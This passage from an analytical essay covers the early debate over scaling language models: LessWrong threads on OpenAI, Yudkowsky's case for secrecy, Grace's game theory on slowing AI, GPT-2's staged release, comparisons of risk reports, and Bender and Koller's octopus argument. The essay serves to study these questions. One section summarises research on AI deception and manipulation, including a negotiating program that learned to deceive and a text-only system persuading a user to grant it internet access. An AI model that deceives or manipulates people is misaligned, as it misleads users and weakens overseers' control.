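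Vaniver preferred to judge particular policies. For example, giving everyone access to AI seemed harmful to Vaniver, and OpenAI had already moved away from that policy. Vaniver guessed that a larger share of technical staff worked on risk at OpenAI than at DeepMind. Vaniver also thought that people who took safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, because they might influence colleagues who had no firm views, perhaps just by eating lunch with them.

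Veedrac, another user, defended scaling outright with a version of the hardware-overhang argument, saying the worst course would be to leave scaling until researchers had solved every hard problem. Veedrac compared enlarging existing models for much less than tens of billions of dollars to refining unexploded uranium a microgram at a time. Companies now spend far more.

Below the question, participants argued about whether anyone else would have scaled language models without OpenAI. One said that Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, apparently to test some software. This participant argued that if OpenAI changed direction, others would reach the same point a few years later. Another replied that a few years could be decisive if AGI was only a decade away, and that in the 86 days since the GPT-3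 paper, nobody seemed to have announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's.

After Amodei, Olah and Clark left OpenAI, someone asked whether their departure had changed anyone's mind. One participant answered no, saying that Amodei had led the GPT-3 project and was "clearly not opposed to scaling things".

Years later, LessWrong users still disagreed about how to read this thread. One called the site's attitude to OpenAI mixed to negative. Another found the top two answers damning, because one recommended jobs at the company and the other welcomed Christiano's work there, which later helped make ChatGPT possible. Both readings are partly right. Pace raised a real objection, but the answers would not have made anyone who wanted to work on GPT-4 feel unwelcome.

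### Yudkowsky's attack and the thread of October 2021

In October 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He was replying in an argument about the social status of billionaires, and was criticizing Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He said that nothing else the people involved in the launch had done in their lives mattered by comparison. Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people who might build AGI.

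A LessWrong user opened a thread to ask what to make of this, and one commenter there made the clearest case against OpenAI's publications. The commenter argued that OpenAI had made it harder to agree to slow down, because there were now two leading AGI laboratories instead of one. Many researchers had also come to expect everyone to share methods and even models, so a laboratory that wanted to be careful as AGI drew near would face pressure to publish. And other companies could learn from the published scaling laws and GPT technology what to build and how to profit from it, which would bring in more investment, more competitors and an earlier AGI. The commenter conceded that all this would presumably have happened anyway, only later, and that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

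Others disagreed. One argued that if DeepMind, with its greater resources, had been first to reveal something like GPT-3, the world would have had less time between learning what AGI might look like and having it. Another compared publication to inspections in nuclear arms treaties, arguing that a laboratory that knows its rivals always publish can pause to work on alignment, since it will never be more than a few weeks or months behind. The commenter agreed that leading laboratories should share information with each other once AGI is close, but replied that publishing to the whole world creates more rivals to keep track of.

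That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though neither side had evidence about how laboratories behave. The commenter had described an imaginary meter of the arms race's intensity. When someone asked whether the meter existed, the answer was that nobody seemed to be measuring this.

### Yudkowsky's case for secrecy

In September 2021 Yudkowsky held a long online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous, and a transcript was published that November. In the chat he set out what he wanted from laboratories, mainly secrecy.

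Yudkowsky treated the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up for their own benefit. In his view, they gain status and higher salaries by publicizing results, and the more they reveal, the more time they use up. Keeping a result quiet inside the company uses up the least, followed by announcing it, publishing a paper on the method, releasing the code and releasing the trained model. He didn't expect people to act against their own interests, so he wanted DeepMind in particular to let researchers keep a discovery within a small group and still get promoted for it. He thought the whole company was too large a group, because if 150 people know an idea, some of them will talk about it over a beer.

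He wanted this to start early because he expected that someone would build a system that became more capable when given more computing power, and that for a long time it wouldn't be safe to give it much. The builders would need perhaps two years to align it. If they had published everything up to the last few months, a competitor would need only three months to catch up, then another would catch up, and the third or fourth would give the system too much computing power and kill everyone.

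Even the harshest critic of OpenAI in this group did not think that GPT-3, the company's largest language model, was the kind of system most likely to become dangerous. He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how quickly simple systems improved with more computation, but he also said that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and that he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He seems to have meant that MuZero can search further ahead when given more computing power, while GPT-3 had no comparable way to use it. Language models gained one in 2024, when OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering.

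### Did anyone ask OpenAI to stop training?

The objections look different when sorted by the four things that opposing scaling can mean.

| Objection | Training | Publication | Release | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2017 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRI, 2018 | No | Yes, for its own results | No | Yes |
| Pace, 2020 | Partly, over speed | No | No, praised OpenAI's caution | No |
| Commenter on the arms race, October 2021 | No | Yes | Partly | No |
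| Yudkowsky's chat, November 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The most common objection was to publication. Yudkowsky's Twitter attack on OpenAI fits none of the columns because he objected to the company's founding, as Hoffman partly had. Someone can also want to limit training without thinking badly of OpenAI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) supports a pause in developing superintelligence but describes OpenAI as a net-positive influence on existential risk.

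None of these people publicly asked OpenAI to stop training larger models. The nearest thing to such a demand came in the same weeks as the October thread, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers why they weren't "freaking out" about OpenAI. It listed things that a frightened person might do:

- stop giving OpenAI money, and stop advertising its jobs outside safety
- organise Microsoft's employees to end their company's funding of OpenAI and its supply of computing power
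- get other AI organisations to refuse to hire anyone who still worked at OpenAI in a role unrelated to safety after January 2022

Cutting off Microsoft's computers would have stopped OpenAI from training large models, at least for a while. The post asked why people who claimed to fear extinction weren't advocating this, though it explicitly did not advocate any of it either.

Several AGI safety researchers publicly warned against scaling, so Ellen's claim that its opponents were critical AI researchers is too strong if it is meant to cover everyone. Essays and threads written outside the companies do little to refute the narrower claim that the opponents inside them were critical AI researchers.

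Two insiders did comment in October 2021. One, who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years, supported having the debate in public. This person reported feeling "deeply uncomfortable and anxious" countless times about the possibility of increasing existential risk, and said newer colleagues were suffering in the same way. The other, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt unable to speak freely, partly because they now worked for competitors. The lack of public objections from staff is therefore weak evidence about what they said at work.

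### Why they did not campaign

In an October 2021 thread, Lincoln Quirk voted against discussing OpenAI on public forums at all. Quirk thought the debate would not affect what happened but could start a culture war. Salamon disagreed. She had once acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" of well-informed people were working out which conversations would help, but she now believed in it less. No private forum connected the various organisations and kept a record of what people had said, so she thought they would have to reason in public.

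The fullest argument for keeping quiet concerned how OpenAI employees would react. Many came from the same community as their critics, and they would be hurt to learn that friends were plotting against them, especially friends who didn't know what the company was planning. They might cut off contact. The doubtful ones would leave, and the rest would become more committed and less willing to listen. Hearing bad arguments might also make them resistant to better ones later. On this view, it was wiser to talk to people one at a time. In one example from Hoffman's essay, Christiano was Hoffman's former housemate.

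Vaniver had similarly observed in 2020 that it is easy to name three OpenAI researchers who make the world safer but very hard to name three who make it more dangerous, because of the social consequences and because it might put the people named at risk. This last fear had some basis. A commenter on Hoffman's essay reported that an acquaintance in a top machine-learning group worried less about superintelligence than about "getting murdered by rationalists". Someone replied, begging readers not to consider violence and to look for legitimate ways to fix the problem. An anonymous programmer claimed to have received death threats, though another user pointed out that the programmer had given no evidence.

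Yudkowsky's reason was different. He didn't think a campaign would help. When a guest in the chat suggested spreading public fear of AI research, he asked whether it would gain three months and lose a great deal of goodwill, or gain two years, with everyone dead at the end regardless. He expected politicians to turn the fear into a government project to build AGI first. The guest answered that public hostility had surely delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility was crude, made no exception for good uses and drove the research abroad. I think the guest had the stronger argument here, because crude hostility can still delay research. But Yudkowsky's main point was that delay helps little unless someone uses it to solve alignment, and he saw almost nobody making progress on that.

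### Alexander and Grace on the norm

By August 2022, the question Scott Alexander's readers asked him most often about AI safety was why its advocates didn't oppose the AI companies. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that AI safety worked like an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Greenpeace and Exxon go to the same parties. Safety advocates had even helped found the leading AI companies, so they could hardly treat those companies as the enemy.

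Alexander defended the arrangement and called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". He argued mainly from the race to build superintelligence. Public shaming would work best on the companies most sensitive to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, Facebook might build superintelligence in 2044 instead of OpenAI building it in 2040, and if American regulators stopped Facebook too, China might do it in 2048. (He made up the dates, and admitted that a delay of thirty years could change the answer.) The companies also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. If the movement turned on the companies, it might lose all this, along with the goodwill of the students and academics it hoped to recruit.

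In December 2022 Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long reply to this way of thinking. Grace (2022) wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI down, though many thought it wrong to speed it up. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo". Both essays were written after 2021, and each gives one person's view of a large community, as Grace said of hers. But they agree with each other and with the threads from 2020 and 2021, so the norm probably existed.

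Grace did not have a strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she wanted people to stop rejecting the idea without thought. She said the safety community had spent years on a plan to build a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet considered it too ambitious to ask people not to build a dangerous one.

She first argued that restraint is not unusual. Societies have held back human cloning, nuclear power and much medical research, often for decades, despite large economic benefits. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year.

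Then she took on the arms race with some simple game theory. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. On average, your result is as follows:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
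| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

If one side builds, the other does better to build too, since −6 is better than −10. If one side holds back, the other does better to hold back too, so when both hold back, neither has a reason to switch. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better to build whatever the other does.

If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is better than nothing only when *p* is below 45%. If the other side is already building, joining in has a payoff of −1 − 10*p* instead of −10, which is better whenever *p* is below 90%. With these payoffs, racing is always better below 45%, holding back is always better above 90%, and copying the other side is better in between. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up and that extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of some research. A larger loss lowers the first threshold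 but not the second, because in this game a second builder adds no further danger. The model is therefore most useful for persuading everyone to hold back together, and less useful to a laboratory that is sure its rivals won't.

Grace also objected to people calling it "defecting" to criticise friends at AI companies. She argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think it is a real possibility, so asking them for caution is cooperating with them. If safety advocates kept quiet because the companies might punish them, she thought they should say so and not describe it as loyalty. This seems to me the best point in the essay, since it separates a moral reason for silence from a tactical one. The tactical reason could still be good for someone who depended on a company for access to its models.

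Her last reply was about who "we" meant in all these arguments. Even if a campaign by AGI safety researchers would have ruined their relations with the laboratories, she argued, other people with a stake in AI could have led one. Alexander had already listed some of them when he imagined a political coalition to slow AI down, starting with "algorithmic fairness proponents".

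## Risks that both groups described, and risks that only one did

The coalition that Alexander imagined would have agreed on many of the risks. Between 2019 and 2021, safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped write several accounts of the harms that language models might cause, many of which also appear in the Stochastic Parrots paper. These accounts differed from the paper in their advice about building larger models. The earliest of them came out of the argument over GPT-2.

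### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training code and its dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped that few would do so at first and that researchers would use the delay to discuss the implications of such systems.

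By May it had a method, which was to release one size at a time and study the effects before deciding about the next.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes of GPT-2 as 117 and 345 million parameters. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain got the scores by asking people how credible they found news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real article. The small gain from the third size to the fourth made OpenAI more willing to release the fourth.

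In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned about GPT-2. Many participants in Kreps and McCain's study noticed mistakes in stories GPT-2 had written but explained them away because the stories sounded plausible. At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a team including Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it quickly began to produce text expressing each ideology. Bender and colleagues later relied on McGuffie and Newhouse's similar work with GPT-3.

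OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-2 associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. The two largest versions did not differ significantly in their biases about gender, race or religion. OpenAI published these findings in a model card, a standard format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for briefly describing a model's uses and faults.

Machine-written text was harder to detect than test results suggested. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test set in which half the texts came from GPT-2. But if only one post in 100 on a website were machine-written, then out of 10,000 posts the detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flagged posts would be written by people. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

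Critics of GPT-2's staged release made three main complaints. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, made all three on Twitter, accusing OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. The press did play up the danger. A typical headline was The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums known for disinformation and hate, and found that talk of misusing GPT-2 there probably came from the media attention and had declined by mid-May. They saw few explicit plans for misuse and no actual misuse. These findings fit the complaint about hype, but they are weak evidence for it, because the largest version wasn't yet available and OpenAI couldn't observe what governments were doing.

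Critics concerned about reproducibility objected that outsiders can't check claims about a model they can't run. Withholding GPT-2 did little to stop others from building it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and a group that included students at Brown University had released a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible.

The last complaint was about unequal access. OpenAI gave selected partners early access to the larger versions, often after long legal negotiations. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that private sharing could harm researchers with little computing power, a concern close to one Strubell and colleagues had raised that summer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. A partner chosen by the developer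 might fear losing access if it reported something unflattering.

Others were less sure what OpenAI should have done. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, set out a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen rightly. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Staged release works only if nobody leaks the model. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

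The whole argument over GPT-2 concerned a model that OpenAI had already trained, and the loudest critics wanted the company to release more of it. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody could control research in this area without slowing AI as a whole, which it apparently meant as an argument against such control. GPT-3 followed about six months after the final release of GPT-2.

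Still, OpenAI held back the larger versions in its staged release because it considered them more dangerous. They wrote coherent text more reliably, which made them more useful to someone with bad intentions. Goldberg later criticized Bender and colleagues for presenting harm as a matter of size, but OpenAI had used size as a rough measure of danger two years earlier, while building larger models itself.

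### Five accounts of the risks

The impacts section of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), covers misuse, bias and, more briefly, energy, but not the risk of losing control of AI. AGI safety researchers could have raised that risk there, since Dario Amodei designed and led the research and Jack Clark led the analysis of its ethical impacts.

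To test for bias, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Adding "competent" before the occupation nearly doubled the average lean towards male words, measured on a logarithmic scale, while adding "incompetent" barely changed it. GPT-3 also used words such as "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. Brown and colleagues warned against treating bias as just a number to reduce, and said that research on it should engage with the experience of the people affected, a view similar to that of Bender and colleagues.

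Brown and colleagues cited Strubell's work on energy use but pointed out that the energy used to train a model is spread over everything the model is later used for. Generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. If Patterson and colleagues' estimate of the training energy is right, GPT-3 would have to generate about 320 million pages to use as much electricity as its training did.

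In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), GPT-3's developers expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually hit limits, and suggested adding human feedback or images. They also suggested training one very large model and making smaller, cheaper copies for particular uses. They saw a hint that size might help with bias. In a test of whether a pronoun refers to a worker or to someone else in the sentence, the largest GPT-3 was the most accurate of their models. It was also the only one that did better with female than with male pronouns when the worker was the right answer.

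On 14 October 2020, a week after Gebru submitted her draft for review at Google, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, without saying who made which point. Two of the paper's four authors, Clark and Deep Ganguli, were at Anthropic by the end of 2021.

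The participants discussed bias, disinformation, the effect on jobs, and how to align models with human values. They disagreed about disinformation. One was sceptical of the risk because Photoshop had caused similar fears, and because paying people to write propaganda might still be cheaper than using a model. Some said that companies like OpenAI had no standing to decide for society which biases to remove. Someone suggested, as Strubell and colleagues had, giving universities more computing power.

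Several participants were optimistic that larger models would keep getting better. Some thought that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and participants widely agreed that it should use that lead to set responsible norms. The research questions at the end of the summary include what the limits of scaling are, but not whether developers should stop.

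Neither document discusses models that deceive people. That is a main subject of Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, which came from DeepMind in the same month as the FAccT conference. One of the authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had brought the case for scaling language models with him from OpenAI. By their definition, a system deceives someone when:

1. the person receives a signal from the system, or the system withholds one
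2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if what the signal meant were true
3. it isn't true.

Under this definition, a benefit can be a better score on whatever the system was trained to do. The system doesn't need to intend anything, so the definition avoids a difficult question about what goes on inside it. It also separates deception from error, which is a false statement that gains the system nothing. Developers may never eliminate every error, but they can try to stop rewarding deception. Kenton and colleagues mention an earlier negotiating program that learned to deceive by practising against itself, although nobody had designed it to.

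Kenton and colleagues also considered manipulation, such as flattery, guilt-tripping and threats. A system that can only write text might still persuade someone to give it access to the internet. They disagreed with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had treated systems that only speak as having relatively little potential for harm. They described their work as complementary to the Stochastic Parrots paper and left misuse, job losses and the unfair distribution of benefits mostly to others. They wrote that alignment may become harder as systems become more capable, but they recommended more alignment research rather than a limit on size.

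Nine months later, DeepMind published the broadest of these accounts alongside its Gopher model. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, had 23 authors, including Kenton, Irving and Abeba Birhane, a critical AI researcher. They listed 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
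- false or misleading information
- malicious use
- harm from talking to a system that seems human
- damage to the environment, and unequal effects on jobs and access

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) marks each risk it discusses as either observed or anticipated. Bias and leaks of personal data, for example, had already been observed. In one test, GPT-3 had completed an analogy by matching "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time, and the Korean chatbot Lee Luda had leaked details including names, addresses and bank account numbers.

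The report by Weidinger and colleagues leaves out risks important to each group. It excludes harms from training, such as poor working conditions for people who label data, and barely mentions training's energy use. It also excludes superintelligence and any other risk that depends on abilities several years away. Weidinger and colleagues noted that the datasets behind large models may be too big for existing curation methods and wanted better tools, whereas Bender and colleagues wanted datasets small enough to document.

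*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) made the most direct case that large models could help with safety. It was one of Anthropic's first papers, and many of the people who had led the work on GPT-3 helped write it. It defined an aligned system as one that was helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness included not being offensive or discriminatory. The researchers gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a good assistant. The prompt improved the models' choices between better and worse answers, and larger models generally did better. The prompt also made small models worse at other tasks, but had little or no such effect on large ones.

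Askell and colleagues also worried that success in their own research could cause harm. A technique for aligning a model works with whatever values someone chooses, so it could be used for censorship or oppression. They feared that companies might treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

The table compares these five documents with the Stochastic Parrots paper. "Briefly" means that a document mentions a risk with little analysis. "Concentrated power" includes unequal access to models and their benefits.

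| Risk | Bender and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Tamkin and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Askell and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No | No | Briefly | No | Yes |
| Energy use | Yes | Yes | No | Briefly | No | Mainly from running models |
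| Concentrated power | Yes | No | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | Yes |
| Misdirected research | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deception by the model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Loss of control | No | No | Briefly | Yes | Briefly | Excluded |

Only Bender and colleagues complained that the pursuit of size was drawing researchers away from better work. This was their main reason for opposing scaling, so a laboratory could agree with most of the harms they listed and still reject their conclusion. The GPT-3 paper doesn't discuss loss of control, but the researchers who wrote it may still have been worried about it. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been writing about AI safety since 2016.

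### Fairness research as safety research

Andrew Critch, an AGI safety researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) that critical researchers' work could help prevent human extinction. He gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much new contributions to them would help, but called the scores "entirely subjective".

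Critch gave 8 to accountability, 8 to interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs) and 6 to fairness. He gave 3 to agent foundations, the theoretical work MIRI was known for, and 1 to preference learning, which includes training a system on human feedback. Preference learning had given Amodei's team a reason to build larger language models, and Critch thought it was already receiving plenty of attention.

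His argument for fairness and accountability was about what he called governance demands, meaning public and political pressure on companies to produce or avoid some effect on society. It goes roughly like this:

1. People demand that AI be fair, and may later demand that it not endanger humanity.
2. A company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it.
3. Researchers who have already published a method make that excuse harder to believe.
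4. Each demand that companies meet makes it more normal for society to govern AI at all.

Critch also thought that alignment research focused too much on the case of one person using one AI system. He expected some of the worst dangers to come from many systems serving many people and institutions. Even if every company had a system that did what the company wanted, competition between companies could still end in disaster.

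Paul Christiano replied that alignment reduces risk directly, because a very capable system that tries to do something nobody wants could be catastrophic. He argued that once people can align a system with one user, firms and governments can also use such systems through existing institutions. He agreed that improving those institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims doesn't make society as a whole safer. He thought an AI system also had to be transparent and visibly fair, or people would fight over what it was doing.

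Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. For example, established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that keep out competitors. This seems a serious problem for the fourth step, since society can also get used to governing AI badly. Critch's ranking covered research areas, not how large models should be, but he did worry about speeding up AI. He thought that work on making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions would mostly help companies deploy them sooner. Ellen later made a similar argument, that human feedback had made GPT fit to sell.

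Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe came to safety from critical AI research. Raji is known for auditing commercial AI systems for bias, and co-wrote the model card proposal with Mitchell. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper, she and Dobbe compared the 2016 research agenda with real AI incidents. They found the agenda's vocabulary useful for a range of failures, but argued that explaining how systems and safety measures fail in practice also requires looking at the people and organisations around them.

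Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a program that Amazon trained to rank job applicants. It learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed that penalty, but the program continued to favour men because Amazon's past hiring had done so, and the company eventually abandoned the project. The 2016 agenda is useful for describing a program that does something its designers didn't intend, but less useful for explaining why the hiring record was unfair or who had the authority to cancel the project.

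### Why similar lists led to different advice

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider the harms before deciding whether to build a model. Researchers at the laboratories mostly wrote about models that already existed or that they expected someone to build. Brown and colleagues described the risks of a model they had just trained. Weidinger and colleagues said they were not weighing risks against benefits, so they could not say whether a particular model was worth building. They also set aside the harms of training, which include several of the best reasons not to train a model.

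The two groups also explained the same faults differently. When a dataset taken from the web is full of prejudice and falsehood, Bender and colleagues see the predictable result of collecting more text than anyone can examine. In their view, more scaling tends to make the problem worse, and developers can avoid it by collecting less. Kenton and colleagues call the problem misspecification, a gap between what the designers wanted and what they gave the system to learn from. They treat the gap as an accident and look for better ways to tell the system what people want, which would let developers keep the large model.

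The two groups agreed more about who should fix the problem. Tamkin's participants doubted that companies should decide alone, and Weidinger and colleagues wanted affected communities to take part. But AGI safety researchers relied mainly on the laboratories to test their models, share them carefully and set norms for one another. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI consulted many outsiders and then decided for itself when to publish. Bender and colleagues were more interested in regulation and wanted the people affected to have a say while the design could still change.

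The two groups disagreed most about whether a larger model could be part of the remedy, and both had some evidence. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3 was about as likely to produce toxic text as the smallest GPT-2. Askell and colleagues found that larger models responded better to a prompt describing a good assistant. These results are compatible, because a model of any size that just continues text will also continue toxic text, but a larger model may be better at following an example of good behaviour.

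Askell and colleagues also showed how easily such tests can mislead. When they ran Gehman's toxicity test on their own models, a model would sometimes go on to write the user's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. Including these replies lowered the measured toxicity more than the alignment methods did, so the researchers had to stop the models from writing them.

Larger models follow instructions better, but that doesn't help with every risk in the table. They also memorise more of their training text, generally take more energy to train, and cost more than most universities can afford, and prompting changes none of this. Better instruction-following was therefore a reason to want larger models for someone worried mainly about offensive or dishonest output, but not for someone worried about energy, privacy or concentrated power.

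Askell and colleagues did not assume that size would be enough, even for output. They wrote that if they and others persistently failed to align existing models, this would be a persuasive argument for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". This is the closest any of the five documents comes to a condition for slowing down, although Askell and colleagues didn't say how much failure it would take.

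## Can larger models gain understanding, and what has the record shown?

Askell and colleagues' case for large models rested partly on how well those models followed instructions. Emily Bender had argued in 2020 that a language model cannot understand an instruction, whatever its size. Most of her argument concerns whether models understand, rather than which tasks larger models would fail at, so six years of rapid progress have settled less of the dispute than one might expect.

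### Form, meaning and the octopus

AI researchers often wrote that models such as BERT "understood" or "comprehended" text, and newspapers repeated the claim. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected to this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) and offered definitions in response. NLU stands for natural language understanding.

*Form* is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" is talking about a window. *Meaning* is the relation between the two:

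$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

*E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of intents, and *M* is the set of all pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Listeners do this by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts, with what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", they have to work out that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

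A language model, in Bender and Koller's sense, is a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains expressions and no intents, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairs. They held that this is true in principle, for any amount of text. Their thought experiment goes as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
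2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it is mostly social.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back the kind of praise B used to give. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
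5. A bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means. She would now discover the deception, if the bear didn't eat her first.

A second example involves a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. Asked to run one, it should fail. Bender and Koller agreed that this test would be ridiculous and unfair, but said their point was that the unfairness shows what the training data leaves out. They added that children don't learn language from exposure alone either, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not pick up German.

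Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The remark is in an appendix, but it is the paper's only prediction of a failure that anyone could check.

### Replies to the octopus argument

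Many readers treated the octopus story as a test for language models to pass. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave several of its prompts to GPT-3 within weeks. According to Julian Michael's account of the debate, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Bender answered that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and that it didn't matter exactly when the octopus would fool A. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) later argued that the octopus test has much the same drawbacks as the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

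Michael agreed with Bender about the purpose of the story but thought the GPT-2 experiments were unfair. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a man shouting about a bear probably continues as a story. When a researcher asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ...", its top prediction was "robin". BERT may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had it in a form that predicting a missing word did not reveal.

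Michael's better objection is that the octopus would need little besides text. Suppose it has learned from text where every colour word falls on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool. It swims ashore, and A shows it what "light" and "warm" look like. It can now pick out lavender, which it has never seen. Michael argued that it learned the word partly underwater, from text, and partly on land, from sight. Bender accepted in the conference's online chat that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle use the structure of text to get much further. That concession changes the question from whether text can teach meaning to how much a learner needs besides text.

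The Java example has the same weakness. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that specify what output a program should give for a certain input. Predicting the next token in such a test can amount to running the program. Bender and Koller replied that a human would have to equip the learner to recognise these tests, which would give it partial grounding. Michael doubted this because the tests are easy to spot from their form. He seems right, since a system trained to predict tokens scores better when it predicts the correct output, even if no one has specifically trained it to recognise tests.

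*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) proves that a learner with access to such assertions can emulate the meaning of artificial languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that real language models can do this too. English expressions do not always keep the same value, because what "she" or "there" refers to changes from one sentence to the next.

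Philosophers mostly questioned the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and text contains plenty of evidence about how such words relate to others. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that such theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how thoughts follow from one another, so placing similar words close together isn't enough.

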